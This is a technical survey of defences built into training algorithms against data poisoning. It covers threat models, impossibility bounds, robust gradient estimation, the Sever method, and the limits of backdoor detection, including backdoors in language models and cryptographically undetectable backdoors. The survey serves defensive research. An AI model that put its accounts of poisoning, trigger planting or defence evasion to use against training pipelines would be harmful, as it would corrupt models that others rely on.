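# Defences against data poisoning built into the training algorithm, and the assumptions they rest on

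## How poisoning works and where a defence can sit

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, illustrate it with a spam filter. A company that wants to silence a competitor floods people's inboxes with junk mail that mentions the competitor's name. The filter learns from this mail to treat the name as a sign of spam, so the competitor's real emails go to the junk folder even though the attacker never touched the filter's code.

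The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors, speech recognisers and language models. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that people who build datasets often collect them from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. This gives attackers many opportunities to poison the data. A poison is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered, and the remaining examples are the clean data.

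One defence is to search the dataset for poison and delete it. Another is to leave the dataset as it is and change the training algorithm so that any poison has a limited effect on the trained model.

### One step of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each training example pairs an input with the desired output, called the label. A loss function measures how far the model's output for that input is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all examples small.

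The tool for this is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving the parameters a little way against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step would cost too much, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples at a time. With parameters θ, a batch of m examples whose gradients are g₁ to gₘ, and a step size α (the learning rate), one step is

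θ ← θ − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

An attacker exploits the average in that formula. For example, a model with a single parameter w might predict w·x, with loss ½(wx − y)². The gradient for one example is then x(wx − y). Suppose w is currently 1 and the batch holds nine clean examples, all with x = 1 and y = 2, so the correct value of w is 2. Each gradient is 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, so the average is also −1. With α = 0.1, the step moves w from 1 to 1.1, towards 2.

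Now an attacker adds a tenth example with x = 10 and y = −10. Its gradient is 10 × (10 + 10) = 200. The average becomes (−9 + 200)/10 = 19.1, and the same step moves w to −0.91. With further steps on these ten examples, w settles at about −0.75, which has the wrong sign even though the other nine examples all fit the same positive w exactly.

A more extreme example would do more damage, without limit. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that a single outlier can shift an ordinary average by any amount. A poison this crude would be easy to spot, but with thousands of parameters, an attacker can use many mild poisons that all pull the same way. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that such points can shift the average a long way even though none of them looks unusual by itself. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019)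 tested existing methods on a real spam-classification dataset in which 1% of the examples were poison. Those methods misclassified between 13.4% and 20.5% of test emails, compared with 3% on the unpoisoned data.

### What the attacker is after

An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. For example, an attacker might relabel pictures of dogs as parrots and parrots as dogs, making the classifier worse at recognising both. A targeted attack changes the output on a few chosen inputs. Goldblum and colleagues cite one that makes a speech recogniser misidentify a particular digit when a particular person says it. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow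 sticker on it.

Clean-label attacks cut across these categories because the term describes how the poison looks. Every altered example still carries a label that a human would accept. NIST's example is malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat database but antivirus software assigns the labels. With images, the attacker can slightly adjust the pixels in a photo of a parrot until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a chosen photo of a dog. A person still sees a correctly labelled parrot, but the trained model classifies that dog photo as a parrot. Cina and colleagues point out that this method works when the victim keeps a pretrained network's internal representation fixed and trains only on top of it. If training updates the representation too, the two images' representations move apart and the attack fails.

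The attacker's aim affects what an ordinary accuracy test can reveal to the defender. The test usually reveals indiscriminate attacks, but a model with a backdoor can show no loss of accuracy.

### Before, during or after training

Cina and colleagues sort defences by when they act, and more recent surveys such as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) do the same. Before training, a defender can filter the dataset, typically by removing examples that look unlike others with the same label. After training, a defender can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor and try to repair it. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method, searches for small changes to an input that flip the model's answer and treats an unusually compact one as a likely trigger. It requires the model's parameters and a small batch of clean data.

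Defences that act during training require control of the training. A firm that sends its data to an outside service and gets a model back cannot use them, and a firm that downloads a pretrained model and trains it further can protect only the part it runs itself. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call this family of defences robust training and find that it needs the training data and the freedom to alter the algorithm, but no separate set of examples known to be clean. This is an advantage when nobody can vouch for any of the data.

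Changing the training procedure also lets the defender keep every example and limit how much any one of them can affect the model, whereas a filter must judge each example before there is a model to help. In the ten-example batch above, suppose the procedure caps the size of every gradient at 1. The poisoned example's gradient shrinks from 200 to 1, the average becomes (−9 + 1)/10 = −0.8, and w moves to 1.08, nearly where it would have gone without the attack. The procedure does this without identifying the poison, but the same cap also reduces the influence of unusual clean examples.

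Defences built into training overlap somewhat with filtering, because some of them drop or reweight examples inside the training loop, based on the current model. Trimmed-loss training reselects the lowest-loss examples in every round, so an example left out early can come back. Sever fits a model, scores each example by its gradient, permanently removes some of the highest-scoring examples and fits the model again. Both methods count as changes to the training procedure because their scores come from the model being trained and change as it changes. Both surveys classify them this way.

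### How much the attacker can do

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Theorists use several standard descriptions of what the attacker knows and can change, and how useful a guarantee is depends partly on which description it assumes.

The oldest is Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. Each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution the attacker chooses with probability ε, where ε is the contamination fraction, the share of the training set that is poison. The attacker can only add bad examples and must choose them without seeing the clean ones. The number of poisoned examples is random. With 1,000 examples and ε = 1%, it averages 10 but will often fall anywhere from 4 to 16.

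Strong contamination gives the attacker much more power. The attacker inspects a full clean sample of n examples, then replaces up to εn of them with any data. Sever's theoretical guarantee covers this attacker, but the experiments with Sever used an attacker who only adds examples.

Malicious noise falls in between. Each example independently has probability ε of being selected for the attacker to replace. The attacker can replace the selected examples with anything but cannot choose which ones are selected. Learning theorists call the version where the attacker can choose "nasty noise", and it is close to strong contamination for labelled data.

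An attacker's knowledge of the dataset matters less than one might expect. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved that an algorithm which withstands attackers who commit to an attack before seeing the sample can be made to withstand attackers who see the whole sample but otherwise have the same powers. The method is to collect a larger dataset and run the algorithm on a random part of it. Keeping a dataset secret therefore adds little protection in principle. The result is harder to use in practice, because the required dataset grows with the fourth power of the original size, so an algorithm that needed a thousand examples could need on the order of a trillion.

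The power to choose which clean examples are removed can matter more. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two noise models for efficient algorithms, meaning those that run in reasonable time. If the algorithm has to cope with every possible distribution of inputs, the two models are essentially equivalent, though the guaranteed error can roughly double. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any factor, say 100, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can solve under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. A guarantee against added poison therefore may not hold against an attacker who can also delete clean examples. The learning problem was constructed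 for the proof, so the result does not show that image classifiers have such a gap.

Other descriptions limit the attacker to a fixed number of changes instead of a share of the data. This number, the poison budget k, is how many examples the attacker can insert, remove or alter, though papers count these changes differently. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts insertions and deletions, so altering one example counts as two changes, a deletion plus an insertion. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered images.

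A threat model can also limit the size of each change. In one model from *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), the attacker may alter up to a fixed number of examples and may change each input value in them by at most r, the perturbation radius. This limit suits clean-label attacks, where large changes would make the poison easy to spot, but it fits poorly when the attacker can upload new files. For that case, the paper has a second model in which the attacker swaps in arbitrary examples.

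### A share is not a count

For a dataset of fixed size n, the poisoned fraction ε and the number of poisoned examples k are interchangeable, because k is εn rounded down. As the dataset grows, the same fraction corresponds to more examples. One per cent of 60,000 images is 600 images, while one per cent of a billion web pages is ten million pages. If only 600 of those billion pages were poisoned, the fraction would be 0.00006%.

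Whether the poison is better described as a share of the training data or as a count depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker who runs one in every hundred accounts feeding a recommendation system keeps that share as long as the fake accounts multiply along with the real ones. If the attacker has instead written 600 web pages and is waiting for a crawler, the count is fixed, and every clean page the developer adds lowers ε. A guarantee stated in ε then seems to get safer. Whether the actual danger falls at the same rate is an empirical question, and researchers have measured this for language models.

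The share of poison also varies from batch to batch within a single training run. If 1% of a dataset is poison and each batch holds ten examples chosen at random, about 90% of batches contain no poison, and the rest are at least 10% poison. A defence that works batch by batch has to withstand that higher share.

The two kinds of guarantee also tend to cover different things. Levine and Feizi explain that earlier guarantees mostly concern average accuracy and assume that the clean training data and the test data come from the same distribution. Their own certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit, expressed as a count, can change a given prediction. It does not assume a shared distribution, but it applies only if the attacker stays within the limit.

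Every defence inside training has to assume either a property of the clean data or a limit on the attacker. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, judge most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks, in which the poison looks statistically ordinary. Such attacks are a serious problem for methods that assume poison stands out, but much less of one for methods that assume only that it is scarce. The table gives the main assumption behind each kind of defence.

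| Defence inside training | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Outlier-resistant averaging of gradients | Gradients of clean examples do not scatter too widely |
| Fitting only the lowest-loss examples | Poison has a higher loss than clean data |
| Clipping each gradient and adding noise | The attacker controls only a few examples |
| Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | Poison reaches too few parts to overturn the vote |
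| Training against simulated or bounded perturbations | Real poison resembles the simulated kind or stays within r |
| Separating examples by their behaviour early in training | The model learns poison at a different pace from clean data |
| Robust combination of updates from many participants | Honest participants outnumber dishonest ones |

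## Why every learner has to assume something about the data or the attacker

Suppose a dataset has 100 clean photos of birds, and five of them show a rare species whose correct label is A. An attacker adds one copy of each of those five photos, labelled B. The dataset now has 105 examples, 4.8% of them poison, and each photo of the rare species appears twice, once labelled A and once labelled B.

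In a second possible world, the bird's correct label is B. The five clean photos are labelled B, and the attacker adds five copies labelled A. The resulting dataset is identical to the one in the first world. A training algorithm receives only the dataset, so it behaves the same way in both worlds, and whichever label the trained model gives the bird is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because an algorithm that chooses A with probability p errs with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and at least one of these is a half or more.

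Collecting more data does not help if the poisoned fraction stays the same. If 5,000 of 100,000 clean photos show the rare bird, the attacker can add 5,000 copies and restore the tie. A larger network or a faster computer does not help either.

Defences built into training need an assumption about the data or the attacker to break the tie. If birds that look alike usually share a label, and the rare bird closely resembles a common one labelled A, then A is the better answer. Or suppose the learner is designed on the assumption that the attacker can insert at most four examples, and the training data contains five copies labelled A and four labelled B. B could be correct only if the attacker had inserted all five copies labelled A, so the answer is A.

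An attacker who can relabel clean examples needs even less poison. If the rare group has six photos whose correct label is A, relabelling three of them as B leaves three As and three Bs. The dataset would be the same if B were correct and the attacker had relabelled the other three as A. In this example, 3% poison leaves the learner unable to determine the correct label for 6% of the clean data.

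### How different two worlds can be

The argument only needs two clean distributions close enough for the attacker to hide the difference. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the bird example, TV is 5% because the two worlds differ only on photos that make up 5% of the clean data.

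Let P₁ and P₂ be the clean distributions in the two worlds, and Q₁ and Q₂ the distributions of the poison. Under Huber contamination, where the attacker only adds examples, the learner sees (1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ in one world and (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂ in the other. To make these equal, the attacker in the first world supplies whatever P₂ has in excess of P₁, and the attacker in the second world supplies the reverse. The excess amounts to TV(P₁, P₂), scaled down by 1 − ε because only that share of the data is clean. The attacker has ε to spend, so the disguise works whenever (1 − ε) · TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε, or

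TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

With 5 poisoned examples out of 105, the right-hand side is 5/100, exactly the distance between the two bird worlds.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) turns this into a lower bound on error. Two clean distributions within that distance of each other can have different correct answers. No procedure can guarantee an error much smaller than the largest such difference, however much data it has.

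The bound also shows how much an assumption about the clean data can limit the error. Suppose the task is to estimate an average, ε/(1 − ε) is 5%, and nothing is known about the clean data. Moving 5% of a distribution's probability far enough can change its average by any amount, so the possible error has no limit. If the clean data follow a bell curve of known width, two curves within 5% of each other have averages at most about an eighth of a standard deviation apart. For bell-shaped data with p dimensions and n examples, the best achievable squared error is of the order of p/n or ε², whichever is larger. More data shrinks only the first term. With 100 dimensions and a million examples, the terms are equal at ε = 1%, so up to roughly 10,000 poisoned examples would add little to the error from random sampling. Real gradients may not follow a bell curve, but outlier-resistant averaging needs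 only the weaker assumption that their spread is bounded.

Defences that assume a limit on the attacker can also fail when that limit is slightly wrong. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied tests that decide which of two known distributions produced a contaminated sample. They constructed pairs of distributions, on only three possible values, for which slightly underestimating ε makes a standard robust test no better than guessing: the sum of its two error rates approaches 1 as the sample grows. Overestimating ε is safer, but for some pairs even a slight overestimate greatly increases the amount of data required.

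### The limit for malicious noise

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. It concerns malicious noise, in which chance, at rate ε, picks the examples that the attacker may replace. Let α now stand for the target error, the share of clean inputs that the learned rule may get wrong. (The letter stood for the step size in the training formula earlier.) The learner must get below α with high probability whatever the clean distribution is. Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can do this once

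ε ≥ α / (1 + α)

For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, and for 10% it is 9.1%. The limit holds as long as the candidate rules include a few that agree on some inputs and disagree on others, which is true of nearly every interesting problem.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof with two inputs, u and v. The clean distribution produces u with probability 1 − α and v with probability α. Two candidate rules agree about u and disagree about v, so a learner that picks the wrong rule has error α, which is too high. The attacker controls each example with probability ε and supplies v with the wrong label, so the learner sees v correctly labelled with probability (1 − ε)α and wrongly labelled with probability ε. These probabilities are equal when ε = α/(1 + α), and the data then look the same whichever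 rule is true. If ε is higher, the attacker can produce the same data by supplying honest examples for the surplus.

The attack works because the attacker can concentrate all the poison on one rare input. Diochnos contrasts this with noise that affects only labels. If chance picks 30% of the examples and flips their labels, about 30% of the labels on v are wrong, but the majority is still right, so a learner with enough data succeeds. The same holds for any rate below a half. The problem is no harder if an attacker decides whether to flip each label that chance selects, but it does get harder if the attacker chooses which labels to flip, as the six relabelled birds showed.

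In principle, a learner can come close to the limit. Kearns and Li show that for any finite set of candidate rules, choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest examples succeeds if the noise rate is below α/4 and the sample is large enough, though finding that rule may take an impractical amount of time. The number of examples needed also rises steeply near the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing noise at a rate Δ below the limit needs on the order of α/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where D measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. Cutting Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies the first term by 100.

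The theorem covers learners that must succeed on every clean distribution, and its proof uses a difficult one. A learner that has to succeed only on easier distributions might tolerate more poison, so the theorem doesn't prove that 5% poison will ruin a particular image classifier.

### What assumptions about the data buy

Theorists have studied this question most closely for separating planes. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative, so the weights define a flat boundary between the classes. Such a boundary is easy to find in clean data. With malicious noise and no assumption about the clean data, Kearns and Li's fast algorithm tolerated a noise rate of only about α/d, where α is the target error and d is the number of input values. With 1,000 input values, that is a thousandth of the target error.

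The first assumption to help was log-concavity. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Bell curves and uniform distributions over a ball or a box are examples. Such data form a single clump with thin tails. Most results also require the data to be isotropic, meaning centred on zero with the same spread in every direction.

Under this assumption, poison that pulls hard in one direction can be detected because it increases the spread of the data in that direction. The algorithm in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) looks for directions in which the data spread suspiciously widely and removes the most extreme examples. It then combines many weak classifiers using a form of boosting that stops any single example from gaining too much weight. It tolerates a noise rate of the order of α³/log²(d/α), which falls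 very slowly as d grows but quickly as α shrinks. Ignoring unstated constants, at a target error of 1% this improves on α/d only when there are around four million input values or more.

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) raised the tolerable rate to a constant multiple of α, whatever the dimension. The algorithm starts with a rough boundary and uses only the examples in a band around it, because the remaining candidate boundaries classify nearly all examples outside the band the same way. Within the band, it reduces the weight of examples that together create too much spread, fits a better boundary, then narrows the band and repeats. The narrowest band still holds a share of the clean data comparable to α, so poison at a small enough multiple of α cannot dominate it.

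Log-concavity alone cannot improve that result by more than a constant factor. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a variant of Kearns and Li's construction still works when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Two boundaries that differ by a small angle classify only a thin wedge of inputs differently, and the attacker can fill that wedge with wrongly labelled examples. Assuming log-concavity therefore makes it possible to get near the limit quickly, but does not change the limit.

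A second common assumption is that every clean example lies at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the true boundary. This keeps clean data out of the thin wedge, but does not rule out a rare group elsewhere. Take a common input at (1, 0) and a rare one at (0, 1). One boundary can put them on the same side and another on opposite sides, with both inputs about 0.7 away from either boundary, so the attack on the rare input still works. Long and Servedio's *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* shows how to tolerate a noise rate slightly above αγ with a margin alone. It also proves that methods which minimise a convex loss (a bowl-shaped substitute for the number of errors), such as support vector machines and logistic regression, cannot tolerate a noise rate beyond the order of αγ.

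Combining the two assumptions changes the picture. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, assumes a margin and clean data that form at most 64 log-concave clusters of equal weight. No clean example lies near the boundary, and no cluster is rare. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Discard examples of extreme length.
2. Give every remaining example a weight between 0 and 1, so that the total weight stays high but the weighted spread in every direction is no larger than clean data would produce.
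3. Find the boundary with the lowest weighted hinge loss, a loss that is zero for examples well inside the correct side and rises steadily for the rest.

The proof relies on nearly every clean example having many other clean examples at about the same distance from any given boundary. If the chosen boundary misclassified one of them, the gradients of those other examples would together outweigh those of the poison and push the boundary away, so it could not have been the minimum. The noise rate that Shen's algorithm can tolerate therefore stays constant as the target error falls, and for small enough targets it exceeds α/(1 + α).

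The constant is 1/2³², or one poisoned example in about 4.3 billion. That is above Kearns and Li's limit only if the target error is below about one in 4.3 billion. At any ordinary target error, the theorem guarantees protection against far less poison than their limit permits. For 1,000 input values, a 1% target error and 99% confidence, the stated sample size is about 14 trillion examples. The required margin is at least 85 times the standard deviation within a cluster, so the classes have to be very far apart. The algorithm also needs an upper bound on the noise rate, which is an assumption about the attacker. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants and says this approach cannot get close to a noise rate of one half. The theorem shows that suitable structure in the data can remove Kearns and Li's limit, but nobody could use it to certify a real system.

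Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extended the result to sparse boundaries, which depend on only s of the d input values. The same two assumptions apply. The number of examples grows with s² and the fifth power of log d instead of with d, which matters when only a few of millions of inputs are relevant. The stated noise limit is 1/2²⁸, about one in 268 million. Zeng and Shen add that more careful accounting would raise it to 1/(512k²) for k clusters, or roughly one in two million for 64 clusters and one in 512 for a single cluster. The single-cluster limit starts to resemble a realistic amount of poison.

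### Backdoors and natural features

Theorists who study plane fitting can at least describe the clean data, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) start from this gap and argue that without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

Their main example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so every poisoned image was a correctly labelled cat in a hat. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. As in the two-worlds argument, the same dataset could have come from a world in which people like to photograph their cats in hats.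 In that world, a hat is real evidence of a cat, and a learner that ignored it would lose accuracy.

Some triggers work on models that were never poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to an image makes an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on a model for small images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched models trained on clean data and found natural counterparts to most known types of injected backdoor. One was a small patch that worked like the patches attackers stamp on images. A test such as Neural Cleanse, which looks for compact triggers, could therefore flag models that nobody attacked.

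The hats and tennis balls may show only that some triggers look natural. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give a more general result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They define backdoor detection as a statistical test and prove that no universal detector, one that works without any knowledge of the attacker, can exist unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

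The argument therefore rules out detection without assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption suggests an attack. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network, but an adaptive attack can make them overlap. Others assume a small trigger, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. A third group assumes that poison does not help the model on clean data, which is false for some clean-label attacks. When the researchers tested a defence of this third type, it restored accuracy on triggered images to between 82% and 86% in seven of eight settings, but only to 71% in the eighth, a clean-label attack with 10% poison.

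Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when training includes one more such example. There is good reason to expect a strong trigger, because the attack must have no effect without poisoned examples and a large effect when all of them are present, so the effect must rise steeply somewhere in between. To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models per setting on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Accuracy on triggered images, which had been as low as 11%, rose to between 83% and 85% in all eight settings, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points.

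The assumption failed in one setting with 5% poison, where the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Each model was trained on half the dataset, which already contained so much poison that adding more had no effect. A score based on strength ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one only 61% of the time, where 50% is chance. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised this to 99%. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by looking at the images they had poisoned themselves, which a defender could not do.

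Information from outside the dataset can also break the tie. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a suspect language model with clean models trained by the same recipe. Its detector flagged every backdoor in the tests, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The detector relies on the models sharing a recipe, so a harmless change of recipe looked like an attack. The paper therefore recommends a normalised version of the statistic.

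There are stronger impossibility results, but they assume that the attacker trains the model or controls the randomness of training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptography to build backdoors that only someone with a secret key can exploit, in models that look exactly like honestly trained ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does something similar for networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights. A defender who runs the training and controls its randomness does not face such an attacker.

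A defender who controls training can avoid the question by limiting the influence of every small group of examples. This would weaken the hat trigger, but also any legitimate feature that appears in equally few images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features important for accuracy are this rare.

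## Replacing the average gradient with an outlier-resistant estimate

In the ten-example batch described earlier, nine gradients were −1 and the poisoned one was 200. Their average was 19.1, but their median was −1, the same as each clean gradient. Training with the median would move w from 1 to 1.1, as if there had been no attack.

The data affect each training step only through the average gradient, and the goal is to recover the average that clean data would give. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, therefore treat each step as the statistical problem of estimating the mean of the clean gradients from a list that includes some chosen by an attacker. Any method that solves this problem can replace the average in the training formula. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) gives a general condition for this to work.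 At every setting of the parameters, deleting a small share of the clean data must barely change the mean gradient.

A gradient has one number per parameter. Taking the median of each number separately leaves a small error in each, and these errors add up. In a model with a million parameters, an error of 0.01 in every number puts the whole gradient at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the correct one.

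Discarding the longest gradients does not solve the problem either. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical clean gradient is then about 100 from the mean. If the attacker's gradients look like clean ones with an extra push of 10 in one shared direction, their typical distance is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5. Clean gradients vary in distance by more than that 0.5 difference. Along the shared direction, however, the poisoned gradients average ten standard deviations from the clean mean.

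Modern estimators look for that direction. Like the plane-fitting algorithms, they find it by its unusually large spread.

### Estimating the gradient at every step

Prasad and colleagues build the estimator into ordinary gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every example at the current parameters.
2. Discard gross outliers.
3. Divide the space of gradients into the half of the directions with the most spread and the half with the least. Take an ordinary average in the low-spread half, where poison can do little harm.
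4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside the high-spread half until one direction is left, and average what remains there.
5. Combine the averages into one gradient and move the parameters against it.

With 1,024 parameters, ten halvings are enough to reach a single direction.

Every estimate still has some error, so the proof has to show that errors don't build up over many steps. It assumes that the average loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at least at some fixed positive rate. Because of this curvature, each step moves the parameters towards the minimum, which offsets most of the new error. For example, if each step halves the distance to the minimum and then adds an error of at most 0.1, a model that starts 10 away ends up within about 0.2.

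The proof also assumes that the clean gradients have bounded fourth moments, which limits how often extreme values occur. With unlimited data, the error of each gradient estimate is then on the order of √(ε log p) times the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction, where p is the number of parameters. The proof uses a fresh part of the dataset for every step, but Prasad and colleagues regard this as a convenience that more careful analysis could probably remove.

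They tested the method on simulated linear regression with 10% poison. The error of every competing method grew with the number of inputs, while theirs stayed roughly constant. Their method's error grew in proportion to ε, which is better than the guarantee, probably because the clean inputs followed a bell curve. But once ε was high enough, the parameters stayed at their starting values. The poison was also crude, with inputs far larger than the clean ones.

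A second test used photographs of faces with ten square blocks pasted over them. The task was to reconstruct each face as a combination of 20 standard face patterns, with the covered pixels as outliers. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.21 for ordinary least squares. The best possible reconstruction from those patterns had an error of 0.05. Nobody had chosen the blocks to mislead the algorithm, so the test is evidence about accidental corruption more than about attacks.

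Researchers are still extending this design. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) uses the same gradient estimator with accelerated descent, which needs fewer steps. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) applies the convergence argument to a model that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve. This model's loss is not bowl-shaped everywhere, so the proof assumes a starting point close enough to the right answer. From there, the error again settles at the order of √ε.

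### Sever, line by line

Estimating robustly at every step is expensive, because each step has to examine the gradients of the whole dataset. Sever, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, runs its outlier test only after ordinary training has finished, at a point where the average gradient is close to zero. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Fit the model to the remaining examples with any standard training method.
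2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Put these centred gradients in a matrix, one per row, and compute its top singular vector. This is the direction in which they spread most.
4. Give each example a score, the square of its centred gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the average score is below a limit based on σ, the assumed spread of the clean gradients, stop and return the model.
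6. Otherwise, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score. Permanently remove every example that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

On the ten-example batch, ordinary training ends at w ≈ −0.75, where the clean gradients of about −2.75 each cancel the poisoned gradient of about 24.8. With only one parameter, the direction in step 3 is trivial. The clean examples each score about 7.6 and the poison scores about 614. About 99 times in 100, the cut-off falls above 7.6 and Sever removes only the poison. The second fit then gives w = 2, where every remaining gradient is zero, and the algorithm stops.

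The random cut-off removes each example with a probability proportional to its score. When the average score is over the limit, clean examples cannot account for most of the total score, because the assumption limits their spread. Sever therefore removes at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones on average. Individual runs can do worse, and the proof allows Sever to discard up to ten clean examples for every poisoned one in the original dataset. With 1% poison, it could lose 10% of the data.

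Sever usually needs only a few rounds, and it can use fast existing software for each fit. Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyse a version that filters at every gradient step, much like the method of Prasad and colleagues. This version needs weaker assumptions but runs more slowly, partly because it doesn't keep track between steps of which examples it has filtered out.

Sever's theorem, which covers strong contamination, assumes that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the examples form a clean set whose gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, at every setting of the parameters. The average gradient of this set must also lie within σ√ε of the true mean gradient. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns an approximate critical point, where the true average loss falls no faster than O(σ√ε) in any direction, apart from the error of the training method itself.

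The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, though it affects how much data the theorem requires. If the loss is convex, a nearly flat point is also close to the minimum. A neural network can have flat points where it performs badly, so the theorem guarantees less about accuracy for neural networks. The theorem also concerns only the average loss on clean data, so it does not rule out a backdoor.

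### Where the square root comes from

Suppose a share ε of the gradients sits at a distance R from the clean mean, all in the same direction. They shift the overall mean by εR and add about εR² to the variance in that direction. If the filter tolerates an added variance of up to σ², then R can be at most σ/√ε, and the shift at most

ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε

With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the attacker can place the poison at a distance R of at most 10 and shift the mean by at most 0.1. With ε = 0.0001, the attacker can place it at a distance of 100 and shift the mean by 0.01. Cutting the amount of poison by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the largest possible shift only by a factor of 10.

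A better filter cannot avoid this error, for the same reason as in the two bird worlds. Suppose 99% of the gradients are 0 and 1% are 10. If the 1% are poison, the clean mean is 0. If they are genuine, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is about 1, which the assumption allows. The gradients are the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. A bell curve would rule out such a group of distant clean points, which is why the best possible error is then of order ε instead of √ε.

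### Spam and drug data

The spam experiment trained a support vector machine on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, each described by 5,116 numbers. The attacks came from Koh and colleagues' work on poison that evades common filters. With 1% poison, Sever's worst test error was 7.3%, against at least 13.4% for the existing methods mentioned earlier. One of those methods differed from Sever only in scoring gradients by their total distance from the mean, so measuring their distance in the right direction seems to have mattered.

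With 3% poison, Sever's error rose to 13.5%. The error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks but was much higher for the other six. In those six, the first fitted model classified some of the poison correctly and outside the margin. A support vector machine gives such examples a gradient of zero, so Sever could not detect them. Removing other poison moved the boundary, and the missed examples then got high scores. The experiments had used only two rounds of filtering, and a third reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases. The researchers knew to add that round because they could measure the error on clean test emails. A defender without clean data would have to rely on the stopping rule, which needs a value for σ.

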